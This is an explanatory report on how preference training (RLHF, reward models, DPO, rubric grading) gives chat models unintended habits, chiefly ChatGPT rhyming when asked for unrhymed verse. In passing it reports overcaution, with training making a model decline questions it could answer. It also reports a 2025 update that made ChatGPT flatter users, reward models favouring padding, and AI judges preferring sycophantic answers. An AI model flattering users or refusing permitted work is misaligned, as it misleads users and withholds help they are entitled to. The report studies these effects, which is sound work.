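# Unintended habits in chatbots trained on human preferences: the poem that would not stop rhyming, and related cases

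## How a chat model is trained on human preferences

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT get part of their manner from a stage of training in which people compare answers and pick the ones they prefer. The developer then adjusts the underlying model so that it writes more answers like the ones they picked. By late 2023, some form of this preference training had become a basic requirement for a good model, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The training also produces unintended habits. In the best-known case, for most of 2023 and well into 2024, a user who asked ChatGPT for a poem that did not rhyme usually got rhyming quatrains.

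A quatrain is a four-line stanza. In popular English verse it usually has end rhyme, meaning that the last words of certain lines share an ending sound, as "night" and "light" do. The rhymes may come in adjacent pairs (AABB) or alternate (ABAB). Free verse has neither regular metre nor regular rhyme, while blank verse, which Shakespeare used in his plays, has regular metre but no rhyme. The user's request could therefore have been met in many ways.

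### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model assigns probabilities to text, which it handles in chunks called tokens, often parts of words. As Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* of his course, the model predicts the next token from the ones before it, and repeating this step produces a whole passage. The model receives each token as the number of its entry in a fixed vocabulary, without its spelling or sound. Any ability a text-only model has to rhyme therefore comes from patterns in writing.

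Training starts with next-token prediction on an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Lambert gives the example of the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, continued with George W. Bush and then went on to Jeb Bush, an internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model built on Llama 3.1, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models produced the correct name, but further training had changed how the second one responded.

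Most later work started from OpenAI's recipe. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* to turn the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a sibling of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test, to write good answers to a range of prompts. They then trained the model on these examples, which covered about 13,000 prompts, using the same next-token prediction as before. In this step, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate answers that people have written. For ChatGPT itself, OpenAI (2022) had its trainers write entire conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model.

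Imitation is limited in practice because somebody has to write the good answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that people's relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. For example, plenty of people who could not write a decent poem can say which of two they prefer. The training signal also differs, because SFT rewards the model for reproducing particular tokens, while a comparison covers the whole answer and includes an example of what to avoid.

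### Turning comparisons into a score

Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons by showing each rater between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asking for a ranking. A ranking of four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The comparisons covered about 33,000 prompts. Many of these prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the rater often had to guess what someone else had wanted, and the researchers acknowledged that the guess could be wrong. Any two raters gave the same verdict about 73% of the time.

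These rankings are the preference data. They cannot guide training directly, because the model will write millions of answers that no rater has seen. A reward model extends the raters' judgments to those new answers. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a fine-tuned language model. They removed the last layer, which predicts tokens, and trained the model to take a prompt and an answer and output a single number, the answer's score.

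The link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $r(x, A)$ for the score of answer $A$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a rater prefers $A$ to $B$ is then

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. Suppose 60% of raters prefer poem A to poem B. The odds are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, and the reward gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln 1.5, or about 0.405. A 90% preference corresponds to a gap of about 2.2.

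Training sets the gap between scores using only the raters' recorded choices. The loss for each recorded pair is $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ is the score of the answer that won and $r_l$ the score of the one that lost, and training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss. For the two poems, raters preferred A to B by 60 to 40. If the model gives the poems equal scores, its average loss is 0.693. A gap of 0.405 in favour of A lowers the loss to its minimum, 0.673. A gap of 2 raises it to 0.927, because the loss is then large for the 40% of cases in which B won. An ideal fit therefore reproduces the degree of the raters' preference as well as its direction.

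In this scheme, only the differences between scores matter. Adding ten points to every answer's score changes no prediction, so Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scale until the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. A reward model also has to compress helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and much else into a single number, as *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course stresses. The data show which answer a rater chose but not why, so a rater who picked a poem for its rhymes leaves the same record as one who picked it for its imagery.

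To test how well reward models predict human choices, Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained the models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the unseen group 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the raters they had trained on. The raters agreed with each other 73% of the time, so much of the models' error probably reflects disagreement among people, which no scoring model could remove. The small drop for new raters is partly reassuring, but all the raters worked for the same project under the same instructions, so the test would not reveal a taste they all shared.

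### Training against the score

In the last stage, the reward model replaces the human raters. The chat model receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Ouyang and colleagues used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though in this stage the human feedback reaches the chat model only through the reward model's scores.

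Left to itself, such a process would chase the score wherever it led. The standard objective therefore contains a brake:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set $D$, $y$ is an answer, and $\pi$ is the model being trained, called the "policy" in reinforcement learning. The probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is $\pi(y \mid x)$. The outer $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the inner one over the model's answers, so the first part of the objective is the average reward. The reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, normally taken straight after SFT.

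KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they part. If training has doubled the probability of some answer, that answer enters the average with the value ln 2, about 0.693. The weight β sets the price of such movement in units of reward. At β = 0.1 the doubled answer costs about 0.07 points. A large β holds the model close to its starting point, and a small one lets it go further for the sake of a higher score. (The convention varies. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, put 1/β in front of the divergence, so in their formulas a larger β means more freedom to pursue reward.)

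Rafailov and colleagues give two purposes for the penalty. First, it keeps the chat model's answers close to the kind the SFT model wrote, because the reward model learned from those answers and its scores are reliable only for roughly similar text. Second, it preserves some variety, since a model trained only to maximize the score could end up giving the same few high-scoring answers every time, a problem called mode collapse. How much mode collapse the penalty prevents depends on β and on the rewards.

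The method succeeded by the measure OpenAI cared about, which was how often raters preferred the model's answers. They preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which had the same 175 billion parameters, 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. InstructGPT was also better at obeying explicit constraints in a prompt, such as a limit of two paragraphs. This makes the rhyming habit odd, because "Do not rhyme" is also an explicit constraint, and the chatbot that kept breaking it was trained with a close relative of InstructGPT's method.

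### Shorter routes and newer graders

Running reinforcement learning against a separate reward model is expensive and can be unstable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without both. It relies on the fact that the objective above has an exact solution, in which the reward of an answer equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two answers to the same prompt, that extra term cancels. The chat model's own probabilities can then stand in for the scores, and the loss for a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$ becomes

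$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

DPO's loss is the reward model's loss with a new quantity in place of the reward gap. Training uses the stored comparisons directly to raise the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO on summaries and single-turn dialogue. DPO removes the need for a separate reward model, but the raters' judgments are still its only source of information about which answers are good, so the model still learns whatever tastes those judgments contain.

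Recipes have since grown longer. Tülu 3 (2024) went through SFT on about a million mostly machine-written examples, then preference training on about a million pairs, then reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. Lambert now describes RLHF as one piece of a larger process. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company starts with a base model, applies SFT on ideal answers from people or existing models, then uses reinforcement learning with a weighted mixture of reward signals. These signals measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the company's written specification of model behaviour, and whether users like them. OpenAI says the choice and weighting of signals shape the model's behaviour.

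Other models now also do much of the grading that people used to do. According to the preference-data chapter of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, human comparisons are expensive and take skill to gather, and many teams new to RLHF use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead.

A common form of AI grading uses a rubric, a written list of criteria for a particular prompt. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines it as a set of criteria, each covering one dimension of the answer, such as correctness or clarity. A language model checks the answer against the list, and its verdicts are combined into a reward. For the user's poem, one criterion could be "no two lines end in a rhyme". In experiments for *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), training on rubrics of this kind clearly outperformed training on a judge's plain numerical rating.

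Rubric grading takes a lot of computing because a judge has to check every answer the model writes during training against the criteria. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried to reduce the computing needed by using a judge of only 1.7 billion parameters. Training against it raised a model's rubric score on science questions from 0.232 to 0.643. Training against a conventional judge of 8 billion parameters raised the score to 0.594, and judging took more than ten times as long. People can read the criteria in a rubric, unlike those behind a single learned score. But a rubric is written in ordinary language and can be ambiguous or incomplete, and the chat model is still trained towards the grader's verdict.

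### What counts as an artefact

In this report, an artefact is a stable behaviour that training produced and the developers did not intend. OpenAI described one on the day it launched ChatGPT. The model was often too wordy and overused certain phrases. OpenAI attributed this to trainers' preference for "longer answers that look more comprehensive" and to over-optimisation, which means training a model too hard to raise an imperfect score.

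A deliberate policy can look much like an unintended habit from the outside. ChatGPT also refused requests for harmful material, but because OpenAI had trained it to. Telling the two apart takes evidence of what the developers wanted, such as a published specification. An update in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter its users, which OpenAI's specification explicitly discouraged. A deliberate policy can also have unintended effects. OpenAI reported in 2022 that training the model to be more cautious caused it to decline questions it could answer correctly.

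If a model cannot do a task under any prompt, its failure reveals little about what preference training rewarded. Researchers can check whether the ability is missing by trying other prompts on the same model or by testing its base model.

The rhyming habit looks like an unintended artefact of preference training. Older models with little or no such training could write unrhymed verse, so the technology was capable of it. The web essay *Generative AI mode collapse* therefore treats the failure to write unrhymed poetry as a side effect of preference training. The evidence that OpenAI did not intend the habit is weaker. No instruction from the company to favour rhyme is publicly known, but outsiders have not seen everything it told its raters.

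## What happened when chatbots were asked for poems that do not rhyme

Most published counts of rhyme in chatbot poetry measure default style, or how often a chatbot rhymes when the user has left the form open. There is less evidence of chatbots failing to follow a request for an unrhymed poem, and the best-known part of it comes from one user who typed the same request into ChatGPT every week.

### One prompt, week after week

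Gwern Branwen, a writer known for his early experiments with GPT-3's fiction and poetry, asked ChatGPT each week to "write a non-rhyming poem". By the winter of 2023–24 he had done this for about a year, and ChatGPT had kept answering with rhyming quatrains or a ballad. In a separate session, it could explain what rhyme was and even pick out the rhyming words in a poem it had just written. Branwen began to see an occasional poem without rhyme only after the latest update.

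Suppose Branwen generated one poem a week, or about fifty. If ChatGPT had complied even one time in ten, the probability of fifty failures in a row would have been about 0.5%. Such a streak, if he remembered it correctly, would be hard to explain by bad luck. But his observations were informal. He gave no tally and no rule for deciding when a poem rhymed, and OpenAI kept changing the model while he was testing it.

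Branwen also compared ChatGPT with davinci-002, a model that had not gone through the same training. OpenAI offered davinci-002 as a replacement for GPT-3 and described it as not trained to follow instructions, so Branwen gave it a sentence to continue, which said that a non-rhyming poem in free verse came below. The model produced the title "PIZZA" and six lines about tomatoes, sauce and cheese. The lines did not rhyme, though they made little sense and were followed by what reads like a notice about workshop facilitators.

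Branwen then gave ChatGPT, running GPT-4, the same sentence and title. It wrote twenty lines in groups of four. The first group has only a faint rhyme, "artistry" with "creativity". The second rhymes "white" with "unite" and nearly rhymes "toppings" with "stopping". By the last group, all four lines rhyme, on "meal", "real", "appeal" and "zeal". The poem was far more coherent than davinci-002's, but it rhymed, which broke the prompt's only formal requirement.

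The comparison is suggestive, but it consists of one poem from each model. The two models also differed in much more than preference training, including their age and general ability. The comparison does show that an older and weaker model could write unrhymed lines in response to the same prompt that GPT-4 answered in rhyme.

Later in 2024 Branwen reported that, over the year, ChatGPT had gone from never writing an unrhymed poem on request to doing so closer to half the time. Progress was uneven, and some updates seemed to make things worse. He warned that a user needed around ten poems to judge the success rate. Even ten is a small sample. If the true success rate is one half, a batch of ten will contain between two and eight unrhymed poems about 98% of the time. A user who got three one week and seven the next could not tell whether OpenAI had changed anything.

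### Asking for Walt Whitman

People can also ask for unrhymed verse by naming a poet who wrote it. The American poet Walt Whitman (1819–1892) is the usual choice, because nearly all his mature work is in long free-verse lines without regular stanzas.

In *Bits of Grass*, Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2023) asked three OpenAI models for poems in Whitman's style: an earlier GPT-3.5 model, the GPT-3.5-turbo model behind ChatGPT, and GPT-4. They generated 300 poems from each model, using prompts that named Whitman and summarised what the poem should be about. Most of the poems were in rhymed four-line stanzas.

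The researchers then told ChatGPT and GPT-4 that their poems so far had been in rhymed four-line stanzas, and asked for one without that structure. Most of the time, the next poem used it again. This test, by a separate group working in early 2023, is close to Branwen's. The researchers gave no count for these conversations, so the exact rate is unknown.

They also included examples in GPT-4's prompt, which could hold 8,192 tokens, enough for 17 complete Whitman poems with their summaries. Even with 17 examples, GPT-4 still wrote about three out of four poems in the structured, rhymed style.

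GPT-4 usually rhymed when asked for new poems in Whitman's style, and unfamiliarity with his unrhymed verse is a poor explanation. Sawicki and colleagues also asked each model to recite ten of his poems, with five attempts at each. ChatGPT and GPT-4 each reproduced five of the ten almost word for word, with similarity scores above 90%.

To measure how far the imitations were from the originals, the researchers trained a program to tell the two apart. Guessing would have given a score of 50%. For all three models, the program sorted 200 out of 200 test poems correctly, and with the 17 examples in the prompt it sorted 199 correctly. Its accuracy fell to 61.5% for an older GPT-3 model that the team had trained further on Whitman's poems. The program could have relied on any feature of the text, though, so these scores don't measure rhyme.

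Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, found the same pattern by reading poems one at a time. *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024) covers 50 imitations that two other researchers had generated with ChatGPT-3.5, five for each of ten poets. Davis set one aside because it was a quotation from Chaucer. Of the other 49, 42 were in four-line stanzas, five were Shakespearean sonnets and two were couplets. All but six used the simplest rhyme schemes, AABB or ABAB in the four-line stanzas and AA in the couplets.

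The exceptions rhymed too, for instance on the second and fourth lines only. All five imitations of Whitman rhymed, as did all five of Allen Ginsberg, a twentieth-century poet known for long unrhymed lines. ChatGPT imitated mood better than form. Davis found the Whitman imitations celebratory and the Sylvia Plath imitations pained and angry, but the verse form barely changed from poet to poet. This let him distinguish ChatGPT's poems from real ones by form alone, using a rule that attributed sonnets, single couplets and AABB or ABAB quatrains to ChatGPT. The rule correctly classified about 88% of each group.

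ChatGPT wrote the poems Davis read in response to a prompt for a short poem in the style of a named poet, with no instruction to avoid rhyme. His count therefore shows how strongly ChatGPT defaulted to rhyme and how little naming a poet changed that.

### Counting rhymes by the thousand

*Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (Walsh, Preus and Gronski, 2024) covers a much larger set of ChatGPT's poems. Its prompts combined 24 poetic forms or styles with 40 subjects, each in three versions. The basic version named a subject and a form. The second also told the model not to use those words in the poem, and the third told it to write about something specific. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each wrote 2,880 poems, 120 in each style.

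For comparison, they collected 3,692 human poems from the websites of the Poetry Foundation and the Academy of American Poets. Some had more than one form label, so the human sample has 3,874 entries. A program looked up the last word of each line in a pronouncing dictionary and checked whether it rhymed with the last words of nearby lines.

| Measure | Human poems | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
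| Poems with at least one end rhyme | 65.0% | 90.2% | 89.5% |
| Average share of lines that rhyme | 29.5% | 63.9% | 65.2% |
| Quatrains as a share of all stanzas | 16.7% | 66.8% | 59.6% |

The second row is more informative than the first, because a single chance rhyme puts a poem in the first row. Walsh and colleagues also annotated a random sample by hand, with 288 poems from the two models and 138 by people. More than 80% of the models' poems had a pattern of end rhyme, compared with about half of the human ones. The models rhymed every time in some styles that do not require rhyme, such as the pastoral and the aubade, a poem about dawn.

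These totals are weak evidence of disobedience, because they include sonnets, limericks and other forms that are supposed to rhyme. Free verse and blank verse, the two styles most relevant here, together account for only 240 of each model's 2,880 poems. GPT-3.5 wrote 281 poems without a single end rhyme, and GPT-4 wrote 302. Both models could therefore have left rhyme out of every free-verse and blank-verse poem and still produced the totals in the table. The totals don't rule this out, but it is unlikely, since haiku and prose poems probably make up a good part of the unrhymed poems.

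Walsh and colleagues charted rhyme for each poetic style but did not state percentages for free verse or blank verse. In the text, they describe a default style that a prompt could often override. In the hand-annotated sample, iambic metre (alternating unstressed and stressed syllables) was dominant in almost 74% of GPT-3.5's poems but only about 53% of GPT-4's. They suggest that GPT-4 was better at avoiding regular metre in styles that don't use it, including free verse. Prompts did not always override the default, however. When asked for a limerick, which normally has five lines rhyming AABBA, GPT-4 once wrote five quatrains rhyming AABB.

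The human sample has limits too, most of which Walsh and colleagues point out. The two websites favour prestigious and canonical poems in English, the Academy concentrates on American poets, and neither collection is representative by period, race or gender. The mix of forms also differs. Each form makes up about 4% of the models' poems, while sonnets make up 22% of the human sample and prose poems 12%. The gap in the table is large, and the hand count agrees with it, but its exact size depends on the mix of poems in each sample.

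### Counting rhymes where the user wanted none

In *Cultural Collapse*, Heuser (2025) tested more directly whether chatbots follow instructions about rhyme. He wrote 22 prompts, of which eight called for rhyme, eight for unrhymed verse, and six left the choice open. He gave them to nine models, including ChatGPT 3.5 and 4, three versions of Anthropic's Claude, and Google's Gemini Pro, and collected 15,018 poems.

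His program counted a poem as rhyming if at least 40% of its lines ended in an exact rhyme. He checked it against human-written poems that editors had classified. When the program labelled a poem as rhyming, it was right 88% of the time, and it identified 90% of the poems that did rhyme.

When the prompt left the form open, 95% of the poems rhymed. When the prompt called for unrhymed verse, 53% still did. The models varied widely:

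| Model or family | Poems that rhymed when the prompt called for unrhymed verse |
|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 88% |
| OLMo2 | 83% |
| Claude | 50% |
| ChatGPT | 36% |
| DeepSeek | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 | 25% |

All of them responded to the instruction to some degree, since every model rhymed at least 93% of the time without it. ChatGPT's 36% is roughly in line with Branwen's impression that it had come to succeed closer to half the time. Branwen thought that Google's Bard chatbot, then newly based on Gemini, might reliably write unrhymed poems, but Heuser found Gemini Pro the worst of the nine. They may have used different versions, and Branwen was guessing from early impressions.

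The 53% figure covers all eight prompts, only five of which explicitly ruled out rhyme. The other three asked for free verse, blank verse and a poem in the style of Whitman. Every model except ChatGPT tended to rhyme when asked for blank verse, and Heuser suspects that they were less familiar with the form. If so, some failures come from misreading a technical term. ChatGPT handled blank verse but rhymed more often when asked to imitate Whitman, as it had in the work of Sawicki and colleagues. A separate rate for the five explicit prompts would be the best test of users' complaint, and it could be higher or lower than 53%.

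Heuser sorted the human poems by date, which avoids one weakness of the earlier comparison. Rhyme appeared in 84% to 91% of poems for three centuries, then in 70% in the late nineteenth century, 14% in the early twentieth, and 4% among postwar poets. By default, the models rhymed more than published poets of any period since 1600.

Published poets may not be the right standard for comparison. In Rettberg's *Do LLMs normalise or idealise?* (2026), notes from a reading group on Heuser's companion article, the fan-fiction scholar Marianne Gunderson objects that the web is full of amateur poems, which might rhyme much more than literary ones. If she is right, the models' habit of rhyming by default is less unusual than a comparison with modern published poetry suggests. Even so, a model that rhymes when asked for a poem that does not rhyme has failed to follow the request.

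Heuser also ran a test in which the prompt did not mention rhyme. He gave models the first five lines of an existing poem and asked them to complete it, then removed any completions that seemed to come from memory, which left 8,571. The models rhymed less when continuing modern poems than when continuing old ones, but they still rhymed more than the postwar poets had. The excess was large for Claude and small for ChatGPT.

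Heuser ran the same test on Llama 3.1's base model and on the chat model built from it, which gives a better-controlled version of Branwen's pizza comparison. When completing postwar poems, the chat model rhymed about 60% of the time and the base model about 10%. This is only one pair of models, but the comparison uses many poems and removes most of the differences that made davinci-002 and GPT-4 hard to compare.

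### What is known about newer models

The poems described so far came from old models. The largest recent study is Matthews and Hamilton's *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026), which covers 1.13 million poems by 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most of these models date from 2025, and all are much smaller than GPT-3, with between 3 and 32 billion parameters.

Matthews and Hamilton combined 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects. They had 19 language models write a prompt for each combination, so that the results would not depend on one wording, and then gave every prompt to all 16 models that wrote poems. They found rhymes by looking up line endings in a pronouncing dictionary.

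The models produced many different rhymes but relied heavily on a small share of them. Counting only rhymes between lines at most two apart, each model rhymed between 3,794 and 6,929 different words. Yet the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up between 31% and 50% of each model's rhymes. In a set of 1,442 human poems the figure was about 12%, though the comparison is rough because that set is much smaller. The models' other vocabulary was also narrow. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and one of Google's Gemma models used "plea" in 53%.

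This is good evidence that the models of 2025 still had narrow poetic habits. It is not evidence for or against unwanted rhyme, because Matthews and Hamilton chose not to measure whether a poem followed the requested form. If a model rhymed in a poem that was meant to be free verse, they counted those rhymes in its total.

Li, Wang and Wilkinson (2026), in *POEMetric*, tested whether models followed formal instructions, but only for seven fixed forms, such as the sonnet and the ballad. They left out free verse because it is harder to score. They turned the form and theme of each of 203 human poems into a prompt and gave the prompts to 30 models. Some of the weaker models wrote ballads rhyming ABAB when the prompt had specified ABCB. As in the older failure, though on a smaller scale, a familiar pattern replaced the one in the instructions.

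Even the stronger models controlled poetic form unevenly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an accuracy of 0.50 on a rule-based check of metre and rhyme. It did much better when the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, scoring 4.26 out of 5 for form, though Li and colleagues checked a sample of the judge's verdicts against human experts.

In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), researchers coached a language model as if it were a member of a poetry workshop, taking it through drafts, critiques and revisions and distilling rules from them. The model wrote coherent contemporary free verse but could not reliably keep up strict metre and rhyme, the reverse of the old problem. So a language model can settle into unrhymed verse under sustained guidance, without retraining. Because the coaching was much more elaborate than a one-sentence request, the result does not show how often the same model would obey if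 simply asked for a poem without rhyme.

No such count has turned up for the commercial chatbots of 2026. The most recent measured rates for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are Heuser's, for models that the companies have since replaced. The habit is well documented for 2023 and 2024, though Branwen's notes suggest that it was already weakening in ChatGPT by the end of 2024. It is not known how much of the habit remains, but a few hundred poems from each chatbot, all written to prompts that explicitly forbid rhyme, would be enough to find out.

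## How raters' tastes enter the reward model

Heuser compared two versions of Llama 3.1 and found that the chat model rhymed far more often than its base model. Something in the later stages of training had pushed it towards rhyme. One possible cause is the raters' own taste in poetry, which could reach the reward model through ordinary comparisons without anyone at the company writing a rule about rhyme or noticing the preference.

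### From one choice to a general rule

Suppose a rater sees the prompt "Write a poem about the sea" and two answers. Poem A has three cheerful quatrains rhyming ABAB, and Poem B has fourteen unrhymed lines about a fishing harbour in winter. The rater picks A. The training record shows that A won, but not whether the reason was its rhyme, cheerfulness or shorter length.

Training then raises A's score and lowers B's. The worse the reward model predicted the rater's choice, the larger the change. If $d$ is A's current lead over B, the slope of the loss with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d) - 1$. For two poems with equal scores, the slope is −0.5. If A already leads by 2.2 points, a predicted 90% chance of being chosen, the slope is only −0.1 and the comparison changes the scores little.

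The reward model computes every score with the same set of weights, so a change that raises A's score also raises the scores of texts like A. After one comparison, "like A" could mean rhyming, cheerful, short or divided into quatrains. More comparisons narrow this down. Features unrelated to raters' choices appear in winners and losers about equally often, so their effects roughly cancel. The effect of a feature that raters favour, even slightly, accumulates until the reward model has a general bonus for it, which also applies to poems and prompts that no rater saw.

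An invented example shows how such a bonus could override a user's instruction. Suppose raters compared a rhyming poem with an unrhymed one 1,000 times when the prompt left the form open, and chose the rhyming poem 600 times. In another 20 comparisons, the prompt forbade rhyme, and raters chose the unrhymed poem 18 times. Across all 1,020 comparisons, they chose the rhyming poem 602 times and the unrhymed poem 418 times. A crude reward model with a single adjustable bonus for rhyme, fitted to all these choices, would therefore set the bonus at ln(602/418), or about 0.36 points. It would add this bonus to a rhyming poem's score even when the user had asked for no rhyme. A reward model that treated the two kinds of prompt separately would instead subtract about 2.2 points for rhyme when the prompt forbade it.

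Real reward models take both the prompt and the answer as input, so they can in principle learn the exception, but they need examples of it. Twenty comparisons among tens of thousands could easily have little effect, and a data set with no such prompts would contain no direct evidence of the exception.

### Why a rater might choose the rhyming poem

Branwen has proposed that ChatGPT's rhyming began with choices like these. People, including Branwen, had been using OpenAI's models to write poems, and he supposed that raters saw some of those poems. Most raters were not keen readers of poetry, and they had an incentive to work quickly. Anyone can see that "night" rhymes with "light", but it takes more time and experience to judge whether a free-verse poem is good or just prose with line breaks. A hurried rater would therefore tend to pick the rhymed poem.

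Branwen added a second step to explain why the models' rhymes were so bland. He supposed that the reward model, which has no direct access to sound, could reward only rhymes that its base model had already memorised, and that the chat model would then keep to those. Matthews and Hamilton later measured a heavy reliance on a few rhymes, which fits his account but would also fit any other process that favours common word pairs.

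The hypothesis also led Branwen to predict that Claude would avoid the rhyming habit, because Anthropic was training it with feedback from another model that used a list of written principles, none of which favoured rhyme. At least one user in 2023 thought Claude had avoided it. Heuser's figures count against the prediction, since the versions of Claude he tested often rhymed when the prompt called for unrhymed verse. However, Anthropic may have trained those versions differently from the one Branwen had in mind.

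This account depends on ordinary readers preferring the kind of poem that ChatGPT writes. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) tested something close to that in *AI-Generated Poetry Is Indistinguishable from Human-Written Poetry and Is Rated More Favorably*. They collected poems by ten well-known poets and had ChatGPT-3.5 write imitations, which Davis later sorted by rhyme scheme. In the first experiment, 1,634 people who were not poetry experts each read ten poems and guessed whether a person or a machine had written each one. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance, and were more likely to attribute ChatGPT's poems to a human than they were the real poems.

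In a second experiment, 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities. They rated the imitations higher than the real poems on qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery suggest that the imitations were simpler and easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the real poems for a machine's incoherence.

This partly supports Branwen's first premise. The readers were non-experts, and nearly all the imitations were in simple rhymed forms. But the two sets of poems differed in more than rhyme. The imitations were in plain modern English, while the real poems included some by Chaucer. Some of the real poems also rhymed, so the experiments did not directly compare rhyme with free verse.

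Porter and Machery collected the ratings from volunteers in a poetry experiment, long after OpenAI had built the model that wrote the imitations, so the ratings were not part of its training data. They show that many people like the poems a preference-trained model writes, but not that the same taste shaped its training. A direct test would give raters two versions of one poem that differed only in rhyme. Researchers have run that kind of test on other features of chatbot prose.

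### Whose preference is it?

If a reward model gives rhyme too much weight, the cause could be any of three things. People in general may like rhyme, in which case the reward model has correctly copied a common taste. The company's raters may like rhyme more than its users do, in which case a different group of raters would have produced different scores. Or the raters may have had only a slight preference, which the reward model exaggerated. Telling these apart requires measuring separately which responses the reward model scores highly, which ones its raters chose, and which ones other people would choose.

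Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made all three measurements for five features: length, structure (mainly use of lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinions and echoing their language) and vagueness.

The researchers started with an answer from GPT-4o and had the same model rewrite it to exaggerate one feature. To exaggerate jargon, for example, it replaced "blood pressure" with talk of "hemodynamic homeostasis". Rewriting tends to change other things about a text, so comparing this version with the original would have been misleading. GPT-4o therefore rewrote the exaggerated version to remove the feature, and the researchers compared the two rewrites.

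For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. Most of the judges were paid participants in the United States and Britain. For vagueness, where the questions were about research on language processing, three of the researchers judged the pairs. The team then scored the same kinds of pairs with four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data.

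| Exaggerated feature | How often reward models scored it higher | How often people preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |

With so few pairs, the human percentages could be off by about ten points in either direction. The gaps for length and jargon are each about 26 points, which is too large to be due to the small sample size.

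The reward models and the human judges both heavily favoured lists. They differed on length, with the reward models usually scoring the padded answer higher and people usually preferring the shorter one.

The reward models picked the jargon-heavy version slightly less than half the time, so they showed almost no preference about something that most people disliked. Their choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the jargon pairs. Unrelated choices would have differed on about 49%, so the models' scores carried essentially no information about what people wanted on jargon.

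Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork data. When only one answer used a list, it won 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. This slight preference for jargon is hard to reconcile with the 20.9% in the controlled test.

One explanation is that jargon in ordinary answers comes with other things raters value, such as specialist knowledge. Raters may choose the more expert answer despite its jargon, and the reward model then learns to reward the jargon too. The controlled test removed that advantage, so people could react to the jargon alone.

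However, the people in the controlled test had not labelled the training data, so differences between the two groups could also explain part of the gap. Having the original raters judge the rewritten pairs would show how much of the gap comes from an unrepresentative sample and how much from a mistake by the reward model.

Replacing the raters with a language model would not necessarily help, because its choices can be more biased than theirs. Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose between the answers directly. These models picked the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

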